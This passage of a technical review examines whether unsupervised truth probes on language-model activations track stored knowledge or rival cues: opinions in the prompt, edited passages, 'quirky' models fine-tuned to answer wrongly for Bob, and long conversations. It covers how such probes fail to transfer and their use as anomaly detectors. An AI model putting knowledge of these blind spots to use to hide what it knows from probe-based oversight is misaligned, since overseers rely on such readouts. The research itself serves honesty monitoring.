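| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

This is a clear case of an unsupervised direction giving the right answer while the output mostly gives the rival one, and it is much stronger evidence than the misleading prefix. Laurito and colleagues think the difference from Chinchilla is probably due to size, because a 7-billion-parameter model may not represent Alice's implied opinion as clearly. T5-FLAN-XXL fits that explanation, but its training also differs from Chinchilla's. If size is the reason, directions that ignore a rival answer in a small model may follow it in a larger one.

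### Changing only the instructions

The wording of a prompt can change the direction even when the prompt contains no rival answer. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They compared a plain prompt, one that introduced a professor who takes each question literally and avoids popular myths, and one that gave the same instructions without the professor. On Chinchilla, both longer prompts improved the unsupervised methods, especially the top principal component and k-means. The differences were less consistent on the T5 models.

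Laurito and colleagues found the same pattern on Mistral-7B with another set of true and false claims. The top component's accuracy rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with either longer version. CCS rose from 66% to 73% with the longer prompt that left out the professor and to 76% with the one that included him. Logistic regression, which uses labels, was 81% accurate with all three prompts, so the instructions mainly changed how easily an unsupervised method could find the right answers.

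Researchers testing edited passages would therefore need to report their exact instructions. Even with the same passages and questions, "Answer using the passage" and "answer from your own knowledge" could produce different directions as well as different outputs.

### Professors, punctuation and politics

Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to Llama 3.1 8B and to more realistic data. They showed the model school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. In one version, the prompt also said that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In another, one solution had odd punctuation, and in a third, one solution was in the past or future tense.

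The professor's endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the prompt had odd punctuation, and within 2 points when its tense was changed. The methods included CCS, the top component, probes with random weights, a probe fitted on labelled number comparisons, and several ways of prompting the model directly.

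The professor is right on half the items, where the endorsement should raise accuracy if it has any effect. If accuracy doesn't fall on that half, a 10-point overall loss means a loss of at least 20 points on the items where the professor is wrong, which is still far less than a complete switch to the professor's answer. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement matters more than punctuation or tense because the model represents it more prominently.

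Their second dataset, LIAR, contains political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method's answers still did when it asked whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, on a third dataset, of online comments, most methods predicted toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Explicitly asking about a feature is evidently not enough to direct these methods to it.

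#### Combining many components

The exception on LIAR was a group of methods that sum the scores of the first 128 or 256 principal components. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this advantage did not carry over to the online comments, and that such ensembles help only occasionally. The exception on the comments was a prompting method that repeatedly gives the model its own answers as examples.

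Ensembles might help with edited passages if the stored fact lies along a lower component, but the result would depend on how the ensemble weights the components. One of the two rules Canavan and colleagues tried adds components one at a time and reverses any that agrees with the ensemble so far on half the items or fewer. Suppose one component perfectly tracks passage support and another perfectly tracks the stored fact. At a conflict share of 50%, they agree on exactly half the items, so small errors in either would determine whether the rule reverses the second one.

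The other rule gives more weight to components that do well on labelled number comparisons. These comparisons come without a passage, so a component that responds only to whether a passage supports a statement should get little weight. This rule therefore looks more promising for recovering stored facts, but it needs labels, and nobody appears to have tried it on edited passages.

### Cluster normalisation as a remedy

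Standard normalisation removes the effect of the answer word but leaves combinations of the answer word with something else, such as "Banana". Laurito and colleagues proposed *cluster normalisation* to remove these combinations as well. For each pair, they average the two activations,

*x̄*ᵢ = ½(*x*ᵢ⁺ + *x*ᵢ⁻),

which cancels what reverses between the halves and keeps what they share. A clustering program then groups pairs with similar averages, for example putting the "Banana" prompts in one group and the "Shed" prompts in another. Finally, the researchers normalise each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, the combination of "Banana" and the answer word is constant on each side, so subtracting the group's averages removes it.

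They compared the two kinds of normalisation on Mistral-7B, using film reviews:

| Added text | Method | Standard normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random word | Top component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Top component | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression reached 94% on the random-word prompts and 85% on Alice's, so cluster normalisation closed much of the gap in three of the four cases. In the other models too, it helped less with opinions than with random words, and on Phi-2 it made the results with Alice's opinion worse. It had almost no effect on the differences between the plain and professor prompts, because there was no added feature to remove.

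Canavan and colleagues retested the method on the maths problems with a professor's endorsement and found no appreciable gain for either CCS or the top component. This may be because Alice's opinions were all "positive" or "negative", which naturally form two groups, while the professor gave a different number for each problem. Whether that number matches the first solution may not show up strongly enough in the average activation for the program to group pairs by it.

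Edited passages pose a more basic problem, which arises even when the clustering works perfectly. In the yes/no format with both candidates, perfect clustering puts the candidates that the passage supports in one group and the unsupported ones in the other. Within each group, "Yes" is then always right or always wrong according to the passage, so normalisation removes passage support. It can also remove some or all of the truth signal. If the conflict share is *q*, a fraction 1 − *q* of supported candidates and a fraction *q* of unsupported ones are true, so in the simplified model 4*q*(1 − *q*) of the truth signal's variance remains. All of it remains when half the items conflict, but none remains when every item conflicts, because every supported candidate is then false and every unsupported one true.

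The clusters could also form around the stored fact. In the yes/no format, the question and the candidate come before "Yes" or "No", so the shared part of the activations may already encode whether the candidate is right. Normalising within those clusters would then remove information about truth and leave information about whether the passage supports the candidate. Laurito and colleagues assume that the averages contain no information about knowledge, which they list as a possible limitation.

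### How closely these rivals resemble an edited passage

These experiments differ from an edited passage in where the right answer comes from and in how often the rival contradicts it.

| Fitting data | Source of the right answer | Rival | When they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | The review in the prompt | A stated opinion | At random, about half the time |
| BoolQ with Alice's opinion | The passage in the prompt | A stated opinion | At random, about half the time |
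| Topics with an anti-capitalist Alice | The text in the prompt | An implied opinion | On every company text, half the total |
| Maths problems with a professor | Calculation | A stated answer | At random, about half the time |
| LIAR | Knowledge from training | The statement's political leaning | No consistent relation |
| Edited passages only | Knowledge from training | The passage | On every item |

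None of the unsupervised experiments tests a stored fact against a conflicting answer in the prompt. In the tests with Alice, both answers come from the prompt. The model may represent a fact from training more or less prominently than the tone of a review it has just read. In LIAR, judging correctness often requires stored knowledge, but the rival feature is a property of the statement itself.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compare those two sources in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, but they use labels. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science and maths questions without any context, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. They labelled the second answer a lie if the model had switched to the expert's answer, and honest if it had kept its original one. Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements could barely separate these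 lies from the honest answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe fitted on all their types of data together did about as well as the best specialised probes. A single linear direction can therefore detect both ordinary falsehoods and departures from the stored answer, but they needed labels covering both to find it.

The other difference is how often the rival answer contradicts the truth. Alice's opinion is independent of the truth, so an unsupervised method can find either one. If every passage contradicts the stored fact, the method can find only a blend of the two, and the results with Alice can't show how such a blend would behave.

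Under the two-feature model, a direction that follows the rival answer when half the items conflict would probably also follow it when all of them do. CCS runs should also stop splitting between two answers, because only one line would remain to be found. Its sign would be harder to determine than in the experiments with Alice.

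## Fitting on agreeing passages and testing on contradicting ones

In the experiments with Alice and the professor, researchers fitted and tested each direction on the same kind of prompt. In ordinary use, someone would more likely fit a probe on questions with accurate passages and later apply it to a question with a false passage. The direction stays fixed while the activations change, so which answer it scores higher depends on how strongly the model encodes truth and passage support in both kinds of prompt.

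### The transfer procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Keep the questions that pass the closed-book check, and divide them into fitting questions and test questions.
2. Build contrast pairs from the fitting questions and their original passages, and find a direction with CCS, the top principal component or the mass-mean difference.
3. Choose the layer and the sign on agreeing items kept out of the fit, then freeze them along with the direction.
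4. Give the model the edited passages for the test questions, and score the stored answer, the passage answer and a third candidate along the frozen direction.
5. Score the same questions with their original passages, and again with passages in which an alias replaces the true answer, to see how much the editing alone disturbs the readout.

A rule that picks the candidate named in the passage could be right on every agreeing item and wrong on every conflicting one. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends comparing each probe with a floor, the score that simple inputs such as the text alone can reach. It then rescales the probe's score by the distance between the floor and a ceiling, the score that the full input can reach. This rescaling doesn't apply when the floor is well below chance, as it would be for this rule on conflicting items. A third candidate that the passage mentions but doesn't support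 is a more useful control here.

### When a frozen direction changes sides

The two-feature model, with truth along *w* and passage support along *c*, shows what to expect. Let the strengths of the two features be *α* and *β* in the fitting prompts, and *α*′ and *β*′ in the conflicting ones. On agreeing items, all three methods find a direction along *αw* + *βc*. On a conflicting item, the stored answer minus the passage answer is *α*′*w* − *β*′*c*. The transferred score is therefore

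(*αw* + *βc*) · (*α*′*w* − *β*′*c*) = *αα*′ − *ββ*′.

A positive score means that the stored answer ranks higher than the passage's answer. If truth has strength 3 and passage support has strength 2 in both sets, the score is 9 − 4 = 5. If the contradiction raises passage support to 5, the score falls to 9 − 10 = −1, and the passage's answer ranks higher. The direction is unchanged and still scores 13 on agreeing items, so high accuracy on those items doesn't show which answer will rank higher when the passage contradicts the stored fact.

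In this example, the switch occurs when *β*′ exceeds 4.5 or when *α*′ falls below about 1.3. Either could happen with edited passages. Repeated mentions of the substitute could raise *β*′, although leftover details about Germany could lower it. A false passage could also lower *α*′ by making the model less confident in its stored fact.

The third candidate lets us measure the two products separately. In the yes/no format, Germany's score minus France's is 2*αα*′, and Taiwan's minus France's is 2*ββ*′. In the second example these gaps are 18 and 20, so the passage's answer scores only slightly higher than the stored one.

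#### Why fitting on conflicting items gives the same winner

A direction fitted only on conflicting items lies along *α*′*w* − *β*′*c*. Fixing its sign on agreeing items means checking whether its dot product with *αw* + *βc* is positive. That product is again *αα*′ − *ββ*′, so in the model the two experiments always favour the same answer, as long as the same agreeing items fix the sign.

The two directions can differ greatly in how reliably they favour the passage. If each pair difference varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, and passage support rises from 2 to 5 as before, the direction carried over from agreeing items follows the passage on about 56% of conflicting items. The direction fitted on conflicting items follows it on more than 99%, but is only 53% accurate on agreeing items. A researcher who used 25 labelled agreeing items to choose the sign of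 this second direction would choose wrongly more than a third of the time, and would then report that the direction almost always follows the stored fact.

#### The general rule for transfer

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a rule for mean-difference probes that does not depend on the two-feature model. Their example is a probe that separates squares from circles, fitted on red shapes and tested on blue ones. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the error rate in the new context is about

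Φ(−*D* cos *φ* / 2*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. *D* is the distance between the two class averages in the new context, *σ* is the spread of the scores, and *φ* is the angle between the class differences in the two contexts. At a right angle the error is 50%. If the cosine is negative, the probe is wrong more often than not, and a wider separation between the classes makes it worse.

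For edited passages, the two contexts are the agreeing and the conflicting prompts. The cosine is 0.38 when the strengths stay at 3 and 2, and −0.05 when passage support rises to 5. A researcher with labels for both sets could measure this cosine directly before scoring any answers.

### Fitting without any passage

Many published truth directions come from statements presented without a passage, such as "Toronto is in Canada". Passage support therefore can't contribute to the fit, and the two-feature model gives a direction along *w* alone. On a conflicting item, this direction's score is *α*′, which is positive no matter how strongly the model encodes the passage.

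This changes if the features overlap. Let *ρ* be the cosine similarity between *w* and *c*. The score becomes

*w* · (*α*′*w* − *β*′*c*) = *α*′ − *ρβ*′.

The direction follows the passage only if the passage's support is stronger than truth and the overlap exceeds *α*′/*β*′. With truth at strength 3 and support at strength 5, the overlap must be above 0.6. The table compares this direction with one fitted on agreeing passages at strengths 3 and 2. Truth has strength 3 in every test. Only the signs can be compared between columns.

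| Passage support in the test | Overlap | Fitted on agreeing passages | Fitted without passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +5 | +3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +5 | +2 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −5.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −8.2 | −1 |

A direction fitted on agreeing passages may follow the edited passage only because truth and support by the passage always coincided in the fitting data. That can't explain why a direction fitted without passages would also follow the edited passage. If one does, the model must be using partly the same direction for "true" and "supported by this text", unless the passage has reversed the truth signal itself.

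A third candidate can reveal the overlap even when the top-ranked candidate doesn't change. For the passage-free direction, Taiwan's score minus France's is 2*ρβ*′, which is zero if the features are separate. With an overlap of 0.5 and a passage strength of 5, the difference is 5, although Germany still ranks first.

There is some reason to expect overlap between directions that track stored facts and directions that track a passage. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes fitted on bare statements also work on questions answered from a supplied passage, though its tests included no passages that contradict stored facts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports that factuality readings can reverse during a conversation.

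### Re-centring and the choice of layer

After freezing a direction, a researcher still has to choose its zero point, by subtracting either the averages computed on the fitting set or new ones computed on the conflicting items. Suppose the stored answer outscores the passage answer by 1.4, and contradicting passages also add 2 to the score of whichever answer comes first. With the old averages, the first answer's score minus the second's is 3.4 when the stored answer comes first and 0.6 when the passage answer does. The first answer therefore always scores higher. If each answer comes first equally often, the passage-following rate is 50%, even though the stored answer has a consistent advantage of 1.4 apart from the order effect. Subtracting the new averages removes the order effect.

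The rule Yang and colleagues derive assumes this re-centring, which works only if the test items have balanced sides. The yes/no format avoids much of the problem because the constant affects both candidates' scores equally and cancels when the researcher compares them.

The result can also depend on the layer. Adarsh and colleagues found that the truth directions with and without a context were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in middle ones. With contradicting contexts, they moved apart again in the later layers of three of the four models. A researcher who tried every layer on the conflicting items could probably find support for either conclusion, so the layer has to be chosen beforehand.

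Even within a layer, the exact point where activations are read may matter. Yang and colleagues prove that, in their networks, two common nonlinear functions weaken the alignment between contexts. They also found that removing nonlinearities helped linear probes transfer better in Gemma 4.

### Models trained to answer differently for Alice and Bob

The most extensive experiments with this kind of transfer use the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains Bob. The truth and the model's output agree on Alice's prompts, as the passage and the stored fact do on agreeing items, but often conflict on Bob's.

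The researchers built 12 sets of yes/no-style questions. Three are about cities, five are about arithmetic, and the others cover book authors, product reviews, science questions and whether one sentence implies another. In each set, Bob's errors follow a rule. In the addition set, Bob accepts the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. In one of the city sets, Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital.

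They fine-tuned eight base models on each set, which produced 96 quirky models. Six were Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They mostly used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

#### Seven ways of fitting a direction

Five of the seven probing methods use labels. Three of these, logistic regression, the mass-mean difference and linear discriminant analysis (which also accounts for the spread within each class), use the last token of the prompt. The other two apply logistic regression and the mass-mean difference to contrast pairs. The two unsupervised methods, CCS and the top principal component, also use contrast pairs.

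In the main transfer test, the researchers fitted each probe on Alice's prompts and applied it to Bob's, scoring only the examples where the two characters give different answers. Averaged over models and datasets, the probes still favoured the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while the model's output favoured Bob's answer. The reverse transfer also worked, in that probes fitted to predict Bob's answers in his prompts did not simply follow the output when applied to Alice's prompts. Both characters' answers therefore seem to be readable whichever name is in the prompt.

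For comparisons between methods, Mallen and colleagues calculate how much of a performance gap a probe recovers:

recovered gap = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Both probes use the final layer. The next table gives average recovered gaps. For the harder tests, "easy" and "hard" mean the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset.

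| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | All prompts to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With labels* | | | |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% | – |
| Mass-mean | 76% | 69% | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% | – |
| Logistic regression on pairs | 89% | 75% | – |
| Mass-mean on pairs | 85% | 72% | – |
| *Without labels, except for the sign* | | | |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
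| Top component | 66% | 54% | 36% |

These percentages are less direct evidence than the test on disagreements, because they evidently include examples on which Bob is right. If only disagreements counted, a probe that followed Bob would score close to zero, but the floor averages 0.53.

Every method did somewhat worse when fitted on easy questions and tested on hard ones, but none failed completely. The best still reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard examples. This matters for edited passages because the closed-book check tends to keep well-known facts, and a direction fitted on those may later be applied to obscure ones.

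#### What happens to the unsupervised methods

CCS and the top component recovered less of the gap than the labelled methods, but across layers and models, their accuracy on Alice's easy examples closely predicted their accuracy on Bob's hard ones, and they rarely switched to following the output. Labelled probes could do extremely well on Alice's examples and still follow Bob's answers on his. If this carried over to edited passages, accuracy on agreeing items would predict performance on contradicting items better for unsupervised directions than for supervised ones. The two-feature model gives no reason to expect that, since all three methods find the same direction on agreeing items.

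Fitting on all the prompts, including Bob's, made both unsupervised methods much worse, even though the researchers used correct labels to set the sign. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reports the same drop for Mamba, a recurrent language model rather than a transformer. One likely reason is that the methods can find a second prominent difference in the mixed data, as with "Banana" and "Shed". The mixed data also include harder questions, on which the truth signal may be weaker, so conflict alone may not have caused the drop.

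The unsupervised methods were also sensitive to wording. When the examples for Mistral 7B used a mixture of at least ten templates, the share of the gap between Alice's easy and Bob's hard examples that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, and the top component's share fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on single prompts rose from 63% to 70%. Placing varied text inside a standard frame that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS to 52% and the top component to 64%. Passages vary far more than these templates, so ending each prompt with the same question would be a sensible precaution.

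#### The layer effect

In middle layers, probes fitted on Alice's prompts tended to give the correct answer for Bob as well. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output instead. The correct answer could still be decoded from the model's activations on Bob's prompts. In the final layer, a probe trained on correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard examples, against 0.867 on Alice's. Transfer sometimes fails in late layers because the direction fitted on Alice's prompts no longer tracks the correct answer on Bob's.

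Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer that is nearly as informative as the best one. They measure how far each layer's AUROC on the fitting distribution exceeds 0.5, and choose the first layer where this excess is at least 95% of the largest. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, they choose the first with at least 0.88. The rule needs no examples from Bob's prompts, so a researcher could apply it unchanged to agreeing passages.

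#### Detecting the conflict instead

The same probes can flag prompts on which the model behaves unusually. Mallen and colleagues recorded each probe's scores across all layers on Alice's easy examples, then measured how far new examples fell from that pattern. This distance distinguished Bob's hard examples from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 for CCS and 0.91 for the top component. The seven methods scored only 0.72 to 0.83 on the science questions, which come with a passage.

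Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wide range of anomaly detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found none that worked across all models and tasks. These detectors might flag a passage that conflicts with a stored fact, but they are too unreliable to replace the closed-book check.

### How a name differs from a passage

Experiments on the quirky models have the same structure as the passage problem. Both fit a direction on prompts where the truth and a rival agree, then test which one it follows on prompts where they differ. The rival also controls the quirky model's output, as an edited passage often does. In terms of the two-feature model, the results suggest that *αα*′ is larger than *ββ*′ in middle layers, and that *ββ*′ can become the larger one in later layers.

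But the fitting data in these experiments are more informative than a set of agreeing passages. Alice's prompts include sums that Bob would accept and Alice rejects, so the probe is fitted on examples where Bob's rule and the truth disagree. Only the model's own output matches the truth on every fitting example. Agreeing passages include no answers that are supported but false, so it is harder to rule out that the direction tracks passage support.

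The name "Bob" also contains no evidence about the answer, whereas an edited passage states a particular wrong answer in the prompt. Bob's wrong answers come from a rule that the model learned from many examples, and the same training required it to keep answering correctly for Alice, which may have encouraged it to keep both answers available. Nothing has trained the model to keep the true answer available when a passage states a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues caution that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the models' natural mechanisms, and that their finding may not extend to ordinary models.

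The science questions are the closest case to an edited passage, since Bob says yes whenever the candidate answer occurs in the supporting text. On these, CCS recovered 53% of the gap in the Alice-to-Bob test, and the top component recovered 71%. When fitted on all prompts and tested on Bob's hard examples, they fell below the floor, to −61% and −88%. This would be consistent with a direction that tracks whether the passage mentions the candidate. However, this is one of three datasets on which the models hardly behaved differently for Alice and Bob, so the gap is small and the percentages are unstable. The passages are also accurate, and Bob's rule counts any mention of a candidate, even if the passage doesn't support it.

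### Why a false context might weaken the stored answer

The quirky models show that a truth direction can persist when the output changes, but not why a model would have one. Ravfogel and colleagues propose an explanation that depends on true statements occurring with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. In a collection of annotated news articles, they found that two events in the same article were both marked as definitely not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict.

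Their toy model learns from sequences of two facts, each with a subject and an attribute, where the attributes are either both correct or both random. When the model reads a subject, it retrieves the memorised attribute and compares it with the one in the text. If they match, parts of the two signals cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalisation step inside the network turns this difference in length into a linear separation between true and false. It also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true statement than after a false one. In a version with more trainable parts, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 training batches, while the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500.

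With an edited passage, this mechanism could weaken the stored answer. When the model reads that the United States declared war on Taiwan, the comparison with memory should mark the claim as false, and the model then lowers its confidence in stored facts for the text that follows. At the question, truth may therefore have a smaller strength *α*′ than after an accurate passage, which would move the transferred score towards the passage answer.

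The researchers found this loss of confidence in Llama-3-8B, using statements about the languages people speak. The model gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. They computed the mass-mean direction at layer 11 and added three times it to every activation in the layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements.

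A mean-difference direction still affects the model's answers after a misleading context. But the experiment does not measure how that direction ranks two candidates, and false statements about other people's languages don't supply a competing answer to the final question. Adding the direction at every token may also work by making the model represent the earlier statements as true, which would restore its reliance on stored facts. With an edited passage, the same change could make the model treat the passage as more credible and raise the probability of Taiwan instead. Adding the direction only at tokens after the passage and recording the probabilities of both answers would help separate these two effects.

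The toy mechanism may not operate in large models. In Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation, which built up gradually over many layers. They did find a similar order of events in that model's training. The model could complete 66% of the test facts by step 20,000 and 88% by step 143,000. Over the same period, the gap in its uncertainty between false and true contexts grew from 0.36 to 0.52. If that trend holds generally, longer training makes a model's confidence in its stored facts depend more on whether the surrounding text is true.

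## Experiments with contexts that contradict what the model knows

No published study appears to have tested a CCS, principal-component or mass-mean direction on entity-substituted passages and reported whether it ranks the passage's answer or the model's stored answer higher. Some of the closest experiments fit truth directions but contradict the model by means other than an edited passage. Others use edited passages but fit probes for properties other than truth.

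Behavioural tests of how models handle such contexts are well developed. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) uses multiple-choice items that include the stored answer, a rival answer and a text supporting the rival. It keeps only items that every model repeatedly answers correctly without the text, and measures which answer each model picks and whether the model mentions the conflict. Both measures describe only what a model writes, so they don't show whether a truth direction would follow the text or the stored answer on the same items.

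### Premises that the prompt affirms or denies

Schouten and colleagues tested truth directions on EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions that come with general facts supporting the right answer. In one item, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt first gives the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, each labeled correct. It ends with one of the answers labeled "correct" or "incorrect", and these two endings form the contrast pair.

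The researchers also ran the items without premises, with the premises called incorrect, with unrelated premises, and with premises made of random letters. Only the prompts that call the premises incorrect contradict the model's knowledge, because the premises are true facts that the model may well have learned in training.

They fitted directions on prompts without premises and on prompts with affirmed premises. Alongside CCS and mass-mean, they used contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), a label-free variant of CCS. CCR searches for a plane through activation space across which the two halves of each pair are mirror images, and takes the line perpendicular to that plane as the truth direction. They did not test principal components.

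The table gives the average probability that each probe assigned to right and wrong answers in Llama-2-7B, at the layer where that probe was most accurate.

| Fitted on | Method | Right answer, premises affirmed | Right answer, premises denied | Wrong answer, premises denied | Wrong answer, premises affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premises | Mass-mean | 71% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| No premises | CCS | 58% | 52% | 48% | 42% |
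| No premises | CCR | 55% | 52% | 48% | 45% |
| Affirmed premises | Mass-mean | 86% | 52% | 49% | 16% |
| Affirmed premises | CCS | 86% | 56% | 44% | 15% |
| Affirmed premises | CCR | 86% | 54% | 46% | 18% |

With a mass-mean direction fitted without any premises, the right answer led the wrong one by 40 points when the prompt affirmed the premises, but by only 8 points when the prompt denied them. Context therefore affects a direction's scores even if the fitting data contained none. CCR's lead changed much less in this model, from 10 points to 4. In Llama-2-13B, however, the two methods responded about equally, with mass-mean's lead falling from 42 points to 14 and CCR's from 40 to 10. CCR's weak response at 7 billion parameters is therefore probably not a general property of unsupervised methods.

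The right answer kept a small average lead in every row, but this might not show that stored knowledge outweighs context. Denying a premise removes a reason for the right answer, often without giving a reason for the wrong one. For example, one question asks what state of matter results when heat pulls electrons away from atoms. A prompt can deny that plasma is a state of matter without stating that the answer is gas. An edited passage does include a specific wrong answer, so it could have a larger effect on a direction.

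#### Trusting the context or trusting memory

Schouten and colleagues defined two error scores to separate these possibilities. Let *p*₀ be the probability of an answer without premises, *p*₊ its probability with affirmed premises and *p*₋ its probability with denied ones. For each item,

E3 = max{(*p*₋ − *p*₀) / (*p*₊ − *p*₀), 0}  and  E4 = |*p*₋ − *p*₊| / |*p*₊ − *p*₀|.

E3 is zero if the probe's output reflects the denial, so that a denied premise does not raise the probability of an answer. E4 is zero if denying a premise has the same effect as affirming it, as would happen if the model relied on its stored knowledge that the premise is true. For example, if affirmed premises raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and denied premises raise it to 0.6, E3 is 0.33 and E4 is 0.67. If denied premises instead lower it to 0.4, E3 is 0 and E4 is 1.33.

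Two other scores measure the effect of premises that should not matter. E1 is the change in probability caused by random letters, divided by the change caused by the real premises. E2 is the same ratio for unrelated premises.

| Model | Fitted on | Method | E1, random letters | E2, unrelated premises | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No premises | Mass-mean | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
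| Llama-2-7B | No premises | CCS | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-7B | No premises | CCR | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | Affirmed premises | Mass-mean | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | Affirmed premises | CCS | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | Affirmed premises | CCR | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Llama-2-13B | No premises | Mass-mean | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
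| Llama-2-13B | No premises | CCR | 1.67 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| Llama-2-13B | Affirmed premises | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-13B | Affirmed premises | CCR | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 1.35 |

Directions fitted with affirmed premises clearly followed the context. Their E3 was close to zero for every method, and their E4 was above 1, which means that a denial typically cancelled more than the premise had added. This is the closest published result to fitting directions on passages that agree with the model's stored facts and testing them on passages that contradict those facts, and it suggests that the directions follow the passage.

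Directions fitted without premises gave less consistent results. In the 7-billion-parameter model, mass-mean leaned towards the context. CCR leaned towards the stored fact, but the premises barely affected it, and dividing by such small effects makes its scores unreliable. In the larger model, both errors were sizeable for both methods, so neither method consistently followed the context or the stored fact.

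A low E4 also doesn't prove that a model is using stored knowledge. Schouten and colleagues ran the same test on SNLI, where the premise describes a picture the model cannot see, so the model has no stored knowledge about whether the description is right. When they fitted the mass-mean direction on affirmed descriptions, calling the description incorrect lowered the probability of a supported statement only from 86% to 79%. E3 was 0.76 and E4 was 0.33. The direction seems to have responded little to the denial, which produces the same scores as relying on stored knowledge.

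Irrelevant premises cause a more serious problem. When directions were fitted without premises, random letters or unrelated facts often moved the probability about as far as the real premises did, and in the larger model they moved it further. A shift along a truth direction when a passage is added is therefore weak evidence that the model used the passage's content. Tests on edited passages need a control with an unrelated passage.

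Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where a probe was accurate but did not respond to premises, because such a probe would reflect only stored facts. They found none in the models they examined. They then compared the original OLMo-7B with a version further trained to follow instructions. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned version, the balance shifted towards E4 errors, so denials had more influence. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with its own evaluation. The comparison covers one pair of models, but people mostly use instruction-tuned models, so it is a reason not to rely on results from base models alone.

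In a final experiment, they changed the premises' activations directly. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they moved affirmed premises towards "false" along each method's direction, then measured the answer along the same direction. Right answers became less probable, by around ten percentage points at most, and wrong answers became more probable. So a premise influences the answer more when the model represents it as more true. If a model represented the claim about Taiwan as false while reading it, the passage should raise the probability of "Taiwan" by less, but no one appears to have measured this.

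### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues studied contradictions much longer than a statement that a premise is incorrect. They replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3, an open model from Google, as though the model had taken part in them. One conversation is about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers then asked yes/no questions, supplied both answers and read the activations at the answer word.

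Lampinen and colleagues fitted their main directions with supervision, using logistic regression on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A direction fitted only on plain prompts reversed when the prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave examples of inverted answers. They suspected that this direction tracked the answer the prompt called for, so they added opposite-day prompts to the fitting data, with labels that still followed the facts.

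By the end of the conversation, even this direction gave false answers higher scores than true ones on questions about the conversation's topic, while answers to generic questions kept roughly their original order. The reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the direction worked at all.

The model's output changed in much the same way. Gemma 3 27B answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none with it. Its accuracy on the consciousness questions fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, but its accuracy on generic facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The direction therefore gave little information about the stored fact beyond what the output gave. In the quirky models, by contrast, directions in middle layers often still tracked the truth after the output had changed.

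The chakra questions are better evidence than the questions about whether a language model has conscious experiences, because the true answer to the latter is open to dispute and the model may have learned its usual denial as a matter of policy. The researchers also tested only a few conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions.

#### What happened to CCS

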